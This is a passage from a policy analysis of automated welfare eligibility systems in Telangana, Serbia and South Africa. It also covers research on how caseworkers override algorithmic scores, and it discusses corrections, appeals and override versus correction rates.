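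Later figures count new cards rather than reversed cancellations. Murthy's *Telangana* (2025) reports that the state received over 2.8 million applications for new cards in the first half of 2025 and had approved 369,095 by mid-July. The total number of cards rose from about 9.5 million that month to 10.5 million in July 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* (2026) and its 2025 report. Some families who had wrongly lost their cards have probably got new ones this way, but the totals don't show how many. The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that the state was still using the same software to assess the new applications.

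### Serbia's Social Card

Better matching would have helped Bismillah Bee but done little for many of the people who lost benefits in Serbia. The Social Card registry often linked a record to the right person, but the record was out of date or was misinterpreted.

Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023) describes how this happened to Dinko, who lived in a household of nine. In April 2023, staff at the social work centre told him the family could no longer receive assistance because his father owned two cars. His father had sold both for scrap many years earlier and did not know he had to deregister them. To avoid tax, scrap dealers in Serbia often do not register the cars they buy from Roma families in their own names. Social workers used to know these records were unreliable and could make allowances, but the registry left them much less room to do so.

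In Mirjana's case, the registry misclassified an accurate record. Her daughter died in February 2023, and a human rights organisation paid 20,000 dinars (about €170) into Mirjana's account towards the funeral. The registry flagged the money as income, and she lost her assistance the same month. She won it back on her second appeal with free legal help, but received nothing from the state during the months this took.

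Amnesty interviewed 21 people who had lost assistance and read five case files. The Serbian authorities rejected its findings. Amnesty accepts that the registry reduced the paperwork for applicants, who used to have to collect many documents. China-CEE Institute's *Weekly Briefing, Vol. 71. No. 1 (RS) March 2024* (2024) quotes a defence of the registry, that social workers can now see property a claimant owns anywhere in the country, rather than only where the person was born or lives.

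Estimates of how many people the registry has excluded require caution. Frota gives a range of 22,000 to 27,000, disproportionately Roma and people with disabilities. Roma Times' *Serbia social cards 22 000 people left without help* reports that 22,000 people lost assistance in the registry's first six months, which matches Frota's lower figure. The ministry did not say whether this resulted from a fairer distribution. *Social Card continues to push poor people out*, by the Serbian human rights organisation A 11 Initiative, puts the losses over four years at more than 60,000. That is almost exactly the net fall in the number of recipients, which includes people who found work, moved abroad or died.

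*Two years of the Social Card Law*, an earlier A 11 statement, acknowledges that the number was already falling before the registry existed. The table combines the statement's figures with later ones.

| Date | Recipients | Average fall per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 244,160 | |
| 2019 | 226,897 | about 1,400 |
| March 2022 (registry starts) | about 211,000 | about 500 to 600 |
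| August 2023 | 176,000 | about 2,100 |
| March 2025 | 152,982 | about 1,200 |
| March 2026 | 150,226 | about 230 |

The number of people on the rolls began falling much faster when the registry started, which suggests that the registry removed people. But a registry that worked perfectly would also remove people, so the trend can't show how many of those removed were still entitled. To find out, someone would have to reopen a sample of the terminated cases. Amnesty has asked for a review of the cases the registry flagged.

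People filed only 1,818 appeals against terminations in those four years. A 11 takes this as a sign that recipients don't know their rights. It could also mean that many recipients no longer qualified. The number of successful appeals would help show which explanation is better. When A 11 raised its concerns, the ministry replied that applying for assistance "is a right and an individual matter for citizens". In April 2022, A 11 asked Serbia's Constitutional Court to review the law. The court had not ruled by June 2026.

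### What a real correction takes

The right correction depends on where the mistake is. In Bismillah Bee's case, the vehicle register was accurate, because Syed Hyder Ali did own the car. Someone had to remove the link between him and her husband and record that they were different people, or the software might link them again at the next update. In Dinko's case, the vehicle register was wrong. In Mirjana's, the bank record was right, and the welfare agency had to stop counting a funeral donation as income.

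A social worker shouldn't be able to edit the vehicle register, because other authorities also rely on it. But she should be able to disregard a doubtful entry when deciding on the benefit, and to send the register's keeper a correction request that the keeper has to answer.

The request needs a deadline. Deadlines now mostly bind claimants. Serbians who lose assistance have 15 days to appeal, and those who miss that deadline must wait three months to reapply. Telangana left Bee's application undecided for four years. Under a simple rule, if the register's keeper doesn't confirm a disputed entry within 30 days, the entry would stop counting against the claimant until the keeper confirms it.

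An agency that corrects a record should also send the correction to every system that has copied the record. In India, all members of a household with a ration card must now complete e-KYC, an identity check that compares their fingerprints or irises with their Aadhaar records. Writing in IDR, Panda and Dash describe a construction worker, Prachi Kumari, who completed the check at a shop near her workplace, but her home state's portal never showed it. By 2018, Telangana was using Samagra Vedika for most of its welfare schemes, so a false match could affect a family's pensions as well as its food aid.

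Correcting a record should also reopen the decisions that relied on the mistake. Serbia's registry seems to reopen decisions only when new information counts against the recipient. According to Amnesty, it quickly flags a person who earns extra income one month, but it doesn't restore the benefit when the income disappears the next month, so the person has to apply again.

All of this is easier if the agency checks the record before it stops the benefit. It could first write to the family, naming the car and its registration number, and ask whether they own it. An official would then need to visit only if the answer left doubt.

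The main objection is that ineligible people would continue to receive benefits during the check. Suppose a state keeps supplying flagged families for two months while it looks into their cases, and a family that it cuts off by mistake takes five years to get its card back. Checking first gives each ineligible family two extra months of rice, but saves each eligible family from losing 60. On those assumptions, the rice saved for eligible families exceeds the rice given to ineligible ones if more than about 3% of the flags are wrong:

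2 ÷ (60 + 2) = 3.2%

If mistakes took only a year to put right, the break-even point would be 2 ÷ (12 + 2), or 14%. This calculation leaves out the cost of the checks, but it also treats a month of rice lost by a hungry family as no worse than a month of rice given to a family that could have managed without it. Telangana has said it linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. If that meant 5% of everyone it checked, rather than of those it flagged, the share of wrong flags could be far higher.

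Telangana now says it checks before cancelling ration cards, at least in some cases. In January 2026, it began a new drive against "bogus" cards. Officials in the former Karimnagar district sent lists of suspect names to ration shop dealers, who had to say whether each person was eligible. According to ETV Bharat's *రేషన్‌కార్డుదారులకు షాకింగ్ న్యూస్!* (2026), officials said that nobody would lose a card merely for being on a list. ETV Bharat's *నెలలుగా రేషన్ తీసుకోవట్లేదా?* (2026) reports that families who had not collected rice for six months would get a field enquiry before any cancellation, and that officials were to solve the problem if the family was eligible.

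This is a clear improvement on cancelling cards without a hearing, if officials follow it. But it relies on dealers, which is a weakness because they are private licence holders, and Panda and Dash report that some have demanded large sums from migrant workers for updating their e-KYC. A dealer's opinion could be a reason to visit a family, but it shouldn't replace the visit.

### Who should have to prove what

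Agencies can reasonably ask applicants for facts that applicants know best, such as who lives in their home and what they earn in cash. But when an agency refuses or stops a benefit because of a record it found itself, it should have to prove that the record concerns the right person, is up to date and means what the agency takes it to mean under the eligibility rule.

The agency can usually check a record much more easily than the person it describes. It can ask the vehicle authority for a registration number, whereas Bee needed a non-profit's help to get one. Bogdan, the Serbian father who said he had no bank account, had to collect proof of that, even though a bank can't confirm that someone has no account elsewhere.

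Access to evidence also seems to matter once a case reaches court. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) groups disputes over government benefits by how much of the evidence the challengers could see. Challengers had full access and succeeded in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case about Medicaid in Idaho, and in *Ledgerwood v. Arkansas*. Challengers to Indiana's automated welfare system had no access and failed. But California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits even though challengers had no access. These cases can't show that access caused the successes, because courts may be more willing to order disclosure when a case already looks strong.

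Making claimants disprove ownership records wouldn't help an agency catch those who hide what they own. The Jordanian villagers who put their cars in an activist's name would have no record to disprove, while the activist would have to show that the cars weren't his. Such concealment is still the best argument for leaving the burden on claimants, because an agency that had to prove ownership would also struggle to catch it.

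Claimants should still have to cooperate. An agency can ask them to answer questions and sign a statement, and it can draw its own conclusions if they refuse without a good reason. If they lie, it can reclaim the money. The auditor in Telangana recommended enforcing penalties for false claims, and an agency can do that while still checking a record before acting on it.

Telangana already required officials to give reasons and evidence when they rejected the system's result. With a small change to this rule, it could have required evidence for accepting the result too. The official who refused Bee would then have had to look up the car, and would have found that it belonged to Syed Hyder Ali.

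## Appeals that repeat the automated check

Most welfare agencies offer people like Bismillah Bee an appeal, which is the obvious place for a human to override an automated decision. In South Africa, people who are refused a Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant can appeal to an independent tribunal, but the rules bar them from submitting information they left out of the original application.

The grant began in May 2020 as emergency pandemic support. It is for adults aged 18 to 59 who cannot support themselves, and about 8 million people receive it, as Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. It pays R370 a month, which is less than the R414.86 that Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) gives as the price of a basket of 14 basic foods in June 2026.

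### How the system checks applicants

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) takes applications online. The regulations let it use a declaration from the applicant, a screening questionnaire and what they call a proxy means test. This test is a pair of automated checks rather than a formula like Jordan's, which is based on housing and assets. SASSA searches for the applicant in government databases, including those of the tax service, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. It also asks the applicant's bank how much money came in that month, and refuses the grant if the total is above R624. It repeats both checks every month.

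The databases still list people who have stopped studying or no longer claim unemployment insurance. The bank check's record of a deposit may be accurate, but the software ignores what the money was for. In a High Court challenge to the system, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) found that the system treated every deposit as income, even though some applicants share an account with relatives.

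Suppose Thandi has no income, but her sister, who has no bank account, has R700 in wages paid into Thandi's account. The check counts the R700 as Thandi's income, and Thandi loses the grant. The organisations that brought the case also alleged that the check counted money twice when relatives passed it on. If so, a R650 gift that a mother forwards to her son could disqualify them both.

The government says gifts and loans should count as income. According to GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury*, it defines income as "any money which the applicant can use in a given month to survive". Someone who receives a R1,000 gift in May would not qualify for May but could qualify for June. This rule is coherent for a monthly grant but harsh, because someone given R650 loses the R370 grant and ends up only R280 better off. The bank check misapplies even this rule when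 it counts her sister's wages as Thandi's income, because Thandi cannot live on that money.

The threshold matched the food poverty line when the government set it in August 2022. Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026) gives the line as R855 a month, so a person who can't afford enough food can now have too much money to qualify for the grant.

### An appeal without new evidence

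A refused applicant has 90 days to appeal on the online platform. The minister of social development appoints the tribunal's members, so the case should reach someone outside SASSA. But under the regulations, an appellant "may not submit any evidence or information" that SASSA did not have at the time of the application.

The application form accepts only the information it asks for, so Thandi can't include her sister's payslip. She can't send it with the appeal either, because it wasn't in the application.

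At a later appeal hearing, Herman van Eeden, counsel for SASSA and the Department of Social Development, said that applicants learn why SASSA refused them and can update their details in the relevant database (Roberts 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). He said the tribunal then verifies the information it gets from the databases. This process could help a former student who persuades the student aid scheme to remove her name, although Twala called it absurd to make applicants responsible for updating the government's own records. The process can't help Thandi, because her bank has nothing to correct and the tribunal would find the same R700.

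An appeal also does nothing for people who never apply. In April 2022 the government cut the income threshold from R595 to R350 and required applicants to apply electronically. Between March and April, applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. About 69% of applicants succeeded in both months, so the approval rate did not reflect the fact that 5.3 million fewer people were getting the grant. Some of them no longer qualified under the lower threshold, but anyone who still qualified and didn't apply had no refusal to appeal. The government raised the threshold to R624 after Black Sash, a civil society organisation, took it to court.

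### What the High Court decided

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules with affidavits from 79 grant applicants. Judge Twala ruled largely in their favour in January 2025, but some of the points recorded in the judgment were government concessions, and the government won on one issue.

| Issue | The government's position | The judge's finding |
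|---|---|---|
| Government databases | Accepted that they were unreliable, but called them a useful tool | Unreasonable and unfair to rely on them |
| Bank check | Said no other method proved income as reliably | Arbitrary, because it ignores the purpose of a deposit |
| Appeals | Conceded that they admit no new evidence, and did not oppose a wider process | Unconstitutional to bar new evidence |
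| Online-only applications | Said they were quick and reduced fraud, and that people could borrow a phone | Unconstitutional, because they exclude people without phones, internet access or computer skills |
| Questions about gifts and other support | Said they were relevant to an applicant's means | Agreed with the government |

The concession on appeals undermined the rest of the government's case. The National Treasury had argued that an appeal could correct the bank check's mistakes and resolve conflicts between the bank and the databases, but this relied on a broader appeal that did not yet exist. Twala added that even a broader appeal would take too long for the people concerned.

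Twala also found that the government used the checks for an "ulterior purpose", to save money by keeping eligible people out. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people might qualify but, by his account, had budgeted for 10.5 million. Kelle Howson, a researcher at the Institute for Economic Justice, told Daily Maverick that officials added the barriers after the Treasury had set the budget. The Treasury denied that motive and said it wanted to exclude people who did not qualify. Twala inferred the motive partly from the fact that the government kept using checks it knew were inaccurate. This inference is reasonable but less certain than his finding that the checks excluded eligible people, which would make them unfair whatever the motive.

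Press reports have sometimes confused the parties' claims with the court's findings. Daily Maverick quotes a passage saying that officials stayed within budget by reducing uptake among deserving people, and presents it as the judgment's own view. The passage comes from Twala's summary of the applicants' argument, although he later reached a similar conclusion.

Twala objected that the regulations left officials with "unfettered discretion" to resolve conflicts between sources, such as when the databases show no income but the bank shows R700. He also said that the bank result took precedence, which is hard to reconcile with this, because officials would then have nothing to decide. Either arrangement would be bad for Thandi. Under a better rule, money belonging to someone else would not count, and an official would decide, with written reasons, whether the payslip proves that the money was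 her sister's. The applicants had asked for a declaration that the regulations were invalid because they did not specify how to resolve conflicts, but the final order does not include one.

The order deletes the word "not" from "may not submit", so the regulation would permit the new evidence it used to forbid. Twala also struck down both automated checks, ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices, and defined income as regular money from work, business or investments.

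None of this took effect, because the government appealed. In March 2025 Twala gave it permission to challenge the whole judgment, on the ground that a case affecting so many poor people deserved a higher court's attention. The applicants had wanted him to limit the appeal to certain orders, but he thought that would cause delay. So even the order on new evidence had to wait, although the government had conceded that the existing appeal process was too narrow.

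### How many refusals are wrong

The highest estimates came from the applicants. In the High Court they cited an October 2021 report, which the judgment attributes to the Southern Africa Labour and Development Research Unit (SALDRU) and a team at the National Treasury. The report concluded from discussions with officials that the unemployment data was one to two years old. It suggested that, because people in South Africa move in and out of work so often, using data this old would lead to the false rejection of 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million.

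The 35% figure is an estimate from the age of the data rather than a count of mistaken decisions, and it predates the R624 threshold. It is a share of eligible people, not of refusals. The report suggested that almost all the refusals might be wrong.

On appeal the applicants' counsel, Jason Brickhill, used a different figure, saying that some sources put database errors as high as 33%, meaning that a third of applicants were wrongly excluded. That would be about 5 million of the roughly 15 million people on the system. Only about 6.5 million people on the system were not receiving the grant at the time, so more than three-quarters of them would have been entitled to it. That is possible, but such a large claim needs better evidence than an upper estimate.

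Brickhill also told the court that people lodge a million appeals a month and that 99% fail, which he called a "massive red flag". The count may include the same people many times, because SASSA makes a new decision every month. So many appeals may also fail because most people who appeal don't qualify. But the failure rate can't show that the original refusals were right, because a tribunal that consults the same records will usually reach the same result. If a third of applicants were wrongly excluded, an accurate tribunal would be very unlikely to reject 99% of appeals.

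### The government's defence

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The government's lawyers defended the system on grounds of fraud, scale and cost.

They have a good point about fraud, since a bank record might reveal income that someone hides in a declaration. Twala accepted that a programme spending public money needs safeguards, yet his order struck down both checks, which would leave SASSA with little besides the declaration and the questionnaire. The applicants had proposed a less drastic fallback, in which SASSA would disregard the bank results only until it had fixed the faults to the court's satisfaction. SASSA could also keep the bank check but ask Thandi whose money the R700 was before refusing her.

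Van Eeden argued that SASSA could not handle 15 million people a month by hand. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports his warning that replacing the automated process with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". That is a good reason not to have an official read every application, but an override needs a person only when someone disputes a result. A million appeals a month would still need many staff, though better first decisions should lead to fewer appeals.

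He made a similar argument for keeping applications online. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA's offices could not help people too poor to buy a cellphone. The government pointed to self-help kiosks, but Brickhill said that SASSA had only piloted them at some offices. In its written appeal, the department also argued that applicants must have digital access because they had complained on X, but people without digital access could not have complained there. SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports the campaigners' estimate that online-only access excludes about 14% of eligible people.

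The Treasury's cost estimates vary with how many people would qualify and how much each would receive. In its written appeal, the Treasury says that paying the current grant to 16.8 million people would cost R70.6 billion a year, compared with R35.2 billion in March 2025. That figure seems to be based on the old grant of R350. At R370, the total would be R74.6 billion, close to the R74 billion that allAfrica (2026) reports from the October 2026 mini-budget. For a higher grant and threshold, GroundUp puts the Treasury's estimate at R139 billion, while Roberts puts it at R109 billion.

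Most of these figures are for a bigger programme. Correcting mistakes under the existing rules would cost less, but it might still be expensive. If SASSA were wrongly refusing 4.5 million people, paying them R370 a month would cost about R20 billion a year, more than half of what the grant costs now. The applicants therefore can't claim both that errors are this common and that correcting them would cost little. Brickhill answered that a government with too little money should openly change the eligibility criteria, which is the better approach. Faulty checks exclude people whose database entries are out of date. A lower threshold would also exclude people, but they would be the ones with more money, and Parliament and the public could see the choice.

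The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November 2026. The government has extended the grant until March 2028. If it loses the case, it wants at least 12 months before any finding of invalidity takes effect. It has cut this year's SRD budget from R36.9 billion to R35.6 billion because fewer people than expected received the grant. It also plans to check recipients against more public records through a new data platform, MzansiXchange. These checks could catch fraud, but they would also give applicants more records to dispute.

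### How many errors an appeal can correct

Even a good appeal corrects only some of the mistakes, because many people never use it. Suppose a programme has 1,000,000 applicants and refuses 400,000 of them, 60,000 wrongly. The correction rate is the share of those 60,000 errors that the programme puts right:

correction rate = share of wrongly refused people who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

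If 10% of the 60,000 wrongly refused people appeal, the tribunal hears 6,000 of their cases. If 1% of these appeals succeed, it corrects 60 errors, or 0.1% of the total. If it allows new evidence and half of the appeals succeed, it corrects 3,000, which is still only 5% of the total.

| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 1% succeed | 50% succeed | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 corrected (0.1%) | 3,000 (5%) | 6,000 (10%) |
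| 30% | 180 (0.3%) | 9,000 (15%) | 18,000 (30%) |
| 60% | 360 (0.6%) | 18,000 (30%) | 36,000 (60%) |

These success rates cover only people who should have got the benefit, whereas Brickhill's 99% covers everyone who appealed. If 10% of the 340,000 correctly refused applicants also appealed, the tribunal would receive 40,000 appeals. Even if it made no mistakes, it would reject 34,000 of them, or 85%, so a programme that published only its rejection rate could look heartless when it was accurate. If the tribunal rejected 99%, at most 400 appeals would succeed, and it would correct at most 0.7% of the wrongful refusals.

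The table also shows that improving the tribunal isn't enough. When only 10% appeal, even a perfect tribunal leaves 54,000 people without money they are owed. To reach them, the agency has to use what it learns from successful appeals. If 500 people win because the student aid scheme still lists them as students, the agency should make a batch correction by finding everyone else it refused because of that scheme's records and checking whether they are still students.

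### What a usable appeal needs

An appeal begins with the reasons for the refusal, which in Thandi's case are the R700 deposit and its date. The Global Center on AI Governance, an outside adviser to the court in the South African appeal, argued that automated decisions about survival support require "individualised, intelligible reasons". At 15 million decisions a month, software would have to write most of these reasons, but it already has a record of the deposit or database entry that caused the refusal.

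Applicants also need a way to appeal offline. Twala's order would let people apply at a SASSA office, but it leaves in place the separate rule that they must appeal on the electronic platform. Someone without a phone could apply in person but would need another person to appeal a refusal for her. The simplest remedy would be to let the same office accept appeals, scan documents and give a dated receipt.

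Allowing new evidence does not guarantee a fresh review. A tribunal could accept the payslip, note that R700 had entered the account, and refuse Thandi again. Twala said that the appeal should be a complete rehearing, but his order only removes the ban on new evidence. The outcome would also depend on what counts as income. If the Supreme Court of Appeal restored the government's definition, Thandi could still win, because the money was not hers to spend. Someone who had received R700 as a gift would lose even after a complete rehearing, because the definition itself would count the gift as income.

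The same distinction matters outside cash grants. In Australia's disability reform, a reviewer who could only order another assessment would probably get a similar standard support package back. She would need the power to change the support itself to meet a need that the package left out.

The tribunal also needs a deadline. South Africa's 90-day limit applies to the applicant, and Twala's order sets no time limit for the tribunal's ruling. For a grant that SASSA decides month by month, a ruling six months later is of little use unless it comes with back pay. Successful appellants must also be paid. Both sides accepted in the High Court that 10 to 15% of approved applicants did not receive their grant each month. If the same share of successful appellants went unpaid, 300 to 450 of the 3,000 in the example would still be waiting for their money.

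Back pay comes too late to feed people while they wait for a decision, so there is a case for paying them during the appeal. Suppose the example programme pays R370 a month and decides each appeal within two months. Paying all 40,000 appellants would cost R29.6 million, of which about R25.2 million would go to people who turned out not to qualify. The total is around 1% of the roughly R2.7 billion the programme spends each year on the 600,000 people it approves. If appeals took six months, the total would be R88.8 million, which gives the agency a good reason to decide quickly.

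Paying people while they appeal could lead them to appeal just for the money. If all 400,000 refused applicants did so, two months of payments would cost R296 million. The agency could limit this by continuing payments only to people who already had the grant and who give a specific answer to the reason for stopping it. First-time applicants would get a quick decision and back pay. The agency should reclaim the money only from those who lied. If Thandi received the grant in April and SASSA stopped it in May because of her sister's wages, she would keep receiving R370 a month until the tribunal had looked at the payslip.

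## How officials use the power to overrule a system

Even if the rules allowed Thandi to send in her sister's payslip, the official who read it might still confirm the refusal. Officials often don't use their power to overrule a system, and when they do, they sometimes make the results worse.

### Why the power goes unused

Frota warns that a caseworker may lack the authority, time, information or incentives to challenge a result. Changing the rules can give caseworkers the authority, but they may still lack the other three.

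Psychologists also describe automation bias, which can cause errors of omission and errors of commission. Suppose Daniel, the caseworker in Rosa's case, now has full power to change her result. If the software doesn't warn him that one of her children is missing from the file, and he fails to notice as a result, he makes an error of omission. If he sees the scrapyard's receipt but trusts the vehicle register over it, he makes an error of commission. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews research in which people relied more on software when tasks were complex or time was short, and less when they had to answer for their decisions. It also describes the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are.

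Officials often have little time for each case. A clerk who handles 80 files in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, and a phone call to the vehicle authority could take longer. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a study of Australian social services, describes time-poor officials who have little chance of spotting less obvious data-entry errors. Internal reviewers often concentrate on basic points such as whether the claimant has a partner.

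Officials may also know too little about the tool to challenge its results. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023), staff in American homeless services described scores they believed were wrong and potentially harmful. They often felt powerless, partly because the people running the system deliberately withheld information about how it worked. Staff could use an alternative assessment or request priority for someone, but they were discouraged from doing so.

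Many agencies also make overruling a system more work than agreeing with it. Telangana required officials to give reasons only when they departed from its system, and Poland's job centres likewise asked staff to justify a decision only if it differed from the computer's. A clerk with six minutes per file therefore has a strong reason to click "confirm".

Fear of blame also discourages officials from overriding a refusal. Suppose Daniel is 90% sure that Rosa scrapped the van. If he pays her and she turns out to have a working van, an auditor will find his name on the override. If he wrongly refuses her, the file will show that he followed the system. Refusing is therefore safer for Daniel, even though it is nine times as likely to be the mistake.

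### Poland's job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres had to use software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help people could get, and people in one profile could get hardly any. The software scored the answers to 24 questions and recommended a profile, which a caseworker could change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) report in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* that staff changed fewer than 4% of profiles.

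Using interviews, documents and statistics, the two researchers found that staff were reluctant to overrule the algorithm even though they were critical of it, so trust in the software doesn't explain this low figure. Staff were critical with good reason. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the tool used unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model. The ministry had also adjusted the formula to put 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others, shares it had chosen in advance, although the law called for help that suited each person's needs.

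*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a mixed-methods study in the Journal of European Social Policy, uses the Polish case to examine what shapes frontline oversight. Earlier research focused on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on software. Sztandar-Sztanderska identifies four other kinds of influence, which come from policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. The 2022 study had already discussed electronic surveillance, local management and working conditions.

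Research on one tool in one country can't establish how much each influence mattered, but it suggests that training Polish staff to be more sceptical would have achieved little, since they were already sceptical.

The 4% also leaves out changes that staff made indirectly. Caseworkers entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions after interviewing the jobseeker, so they could influence the profile by choosing a different answer. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, entering the data required a great deal of judgement, with no legal rule to guide it. *The Automated Welfare State* reports that caseworkers in Ontario also found complicated ways around their welfare software. *An interface first welfare state* describes benefit staff in Britain who use both informal and formal discretion to handle the gap between digital policy and claimants' lives.

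A workaround may get someone the right help, but it leaves no record that the system was wrong, so the agency can't use it to find other people with the same problem. An auditor also can't easily tell whether a caseworker entered an answer to make the decision fairer or to do a friend a favour.

### Officials who noticed wrong scores

The best evidence that officials can catch a system's mistakes comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. Software labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", but staff could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

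A technical fault then fed wrong values into the model, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Excluding cases in which staff had no choice left 11,802 referrals, the county's term for these reports.

Staff overruled 34% of all labels calling for a mandatory investigation, and 43% of those applied by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the score on the screen was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose real score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest.

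The outcomes suggest that staff had recognised real risks. Investigators offered services in more than half of the cases with understated scores that staff had sent them, but in only 15% of the others in the same range.

A label counts as mistaken here if the model would have given a lower score with the right data. The child could still have been unsafe, so some of the 57% may have needed an investigation anyway. The study therefore shows that staff used information beyond the score, but not how many of their final decisions were correct.

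The hotline's staff also had advantages that many welfare officials lack. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, including some that the model had misread. They had done the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions helped, though they couldn't test them separately. Telangana's pension officials couldn't see the vehicle records behind a refusal, so they were much less likely to notice a false match.

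Staff in Douglas County, Colorado, were even less inclined to follow a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports of child maltreatment. The county had randomly assigned teams to work with or without a risk score, and those with a score were told to discuss the report before looking at the score. The study found that seeing the score changed the decision in only two cases, both times from closing the case to looking into it further. It found no significant link between scores and decisions, although with so few reports it could have missed a moderate one.

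The teams never questioned a score that agreed with them. When a score disagreed, they usually looked for a fault in the tool. Some of their explanations were sound, because the tool used historical data and ignored the new report. But some caseworkers admitted that they hadn't read the training materials or didn't know which records the tool used. Their discussions show that people can have poor reasons for rejecting a score as well as for accepting one.

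The order probably mattered, because the Douglas County teams formed their own view first, while a welfare official who opens a file already marked "refuse" starts from the system's answer. Agencies could ask officials to record a view before seeing the result. This might reduce automation bias, but it could also make officials defend their first impression when the score was right.

Other research also suggests that blind deference is less common than many critics assume. *From satisficing to artificing* draws on in-depth interviews with frontline officials, who most often combined the tool's advice with their own judgement. Some ignored the tool, and few deferred to it. But interviews may understate deference because people don't always notice it in themselves.

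*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. It did not reappear among the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment, which took place soon after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits. The researchers suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to bias.

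### Overrides that made results worse

Officials who freely overrule the software can also make worse decisions than it does. Sweden's employment service uses a tool that predicts, from 26 pieces of information, whether a jobseeker will find work within six months. It recommends that people with good prospects search on their own and that others join a programme such as coaching or training. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score behind it, and make the final decision after talking to the jobseeker.

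In the working paper *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) examined 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers about people who became unemployed in 2022. Jobseekers booked a time without knowing whom they would meet, so chance largely determined which caseworker they got. She could therefore compare caseworkers who often overruled the tool with those who rarely did, without worrying that one group had harder cases.

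If programmes go to the people who most need help, those left to search alone should be the ones most likely to find work unaided. Rambjer estimates that the employment rate of those left to search alone was 1.3 percentage points lower than if caseworkers had always followed the tool. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the tool on this measure. More overrides were also associated with lower employment among jobseekers as a whole. The tool was not especially accurate, classifying 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification.

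Poor judgement was probably not the only cause. Some caseworkers recorded that they had let a person search alone because she had good job prospects, and on average these choices were better than random ones. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers may have had other aims, such as giving places to the people they thought would benefit most.

Sweden's caseworkers were also making predictions rather than checking a welfare record. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish predictions about the future from tasks where people can find out the answer. Daniel can find out whether Rosa still owns a van, but a Swedish caseworker can't look up whether someone will have a job in six months. The Swedish result therefore gives good reason to be wary of overrides based on a hunch about the future, but little reason to stop officials from accepting a receipt as evidence.

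Studies of other services have found that human involvement can improve or worsen results. Rambjer cites Grimon and Mills (2025), who found that combining people and algorithms improved outcomes in social services, and Angelova and colleagues (2023), who found that judges' discretion reduced accuracy on average. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, report that including a person made people more willing to use an automated system but made its decisions less accurate.

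### Override rate and correction rate

Agencies sometimes cite the override rate, the share of all results that officials change, as evidence that human review works. On its own, the rate shows very little. Suppose a system produces 1,000 yes-or-no results, 150 of them wrong, and officials change 50. The override rate is 5 percent whether the results they changed were wrong or right.

| | Officials change results at random | Officials know what to look for |
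|---|---|---|
| Results changed | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong results put right | 7 or 8 | 45 |
| Right results made wrong | 42 or 43 | 5 |
| Wrong results afterwards | about 185 | 110 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Correction rate | 5% | 30% |

The override rate is the same in both columns, but random changes leave the programme with more mistakes than it had before anyone reviewed the results. The correction rate shows only part of the difference, so an agency should also count the correct results that officials overturn. An official who reversed every refusal would correct every wrongful refusal but also pay everyone who didn't qualify.

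Even so, a very low override rate can show that review isn't correcting much, provided that the agency knows roughly how often the system is wrong:

highest possible correction rate = override rate ÷ share of results that are wrong

Staff changed 4% of the profiles that Poland's software assigned. Those changes could in theory have corrected every mistake if the software was wrong for only 4% of people, but at most a fifth of the mistakes if it was wrong for, say, 20%. Given the faults that researchers found in the software, it is hard to believe that so few changes were enough, though some staff may have corrected other cases by changing the answers they entered.

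To estimate the share of wrong results, an agency has to investigate a random sample that includes both results officials confirmed and results they changed. Investigating each case fully is slow and expensive, and the truth may still be unclear. An agency can avoid that problem by testing officials on cases where the agency already knows the answer.

### Tests with planted errors

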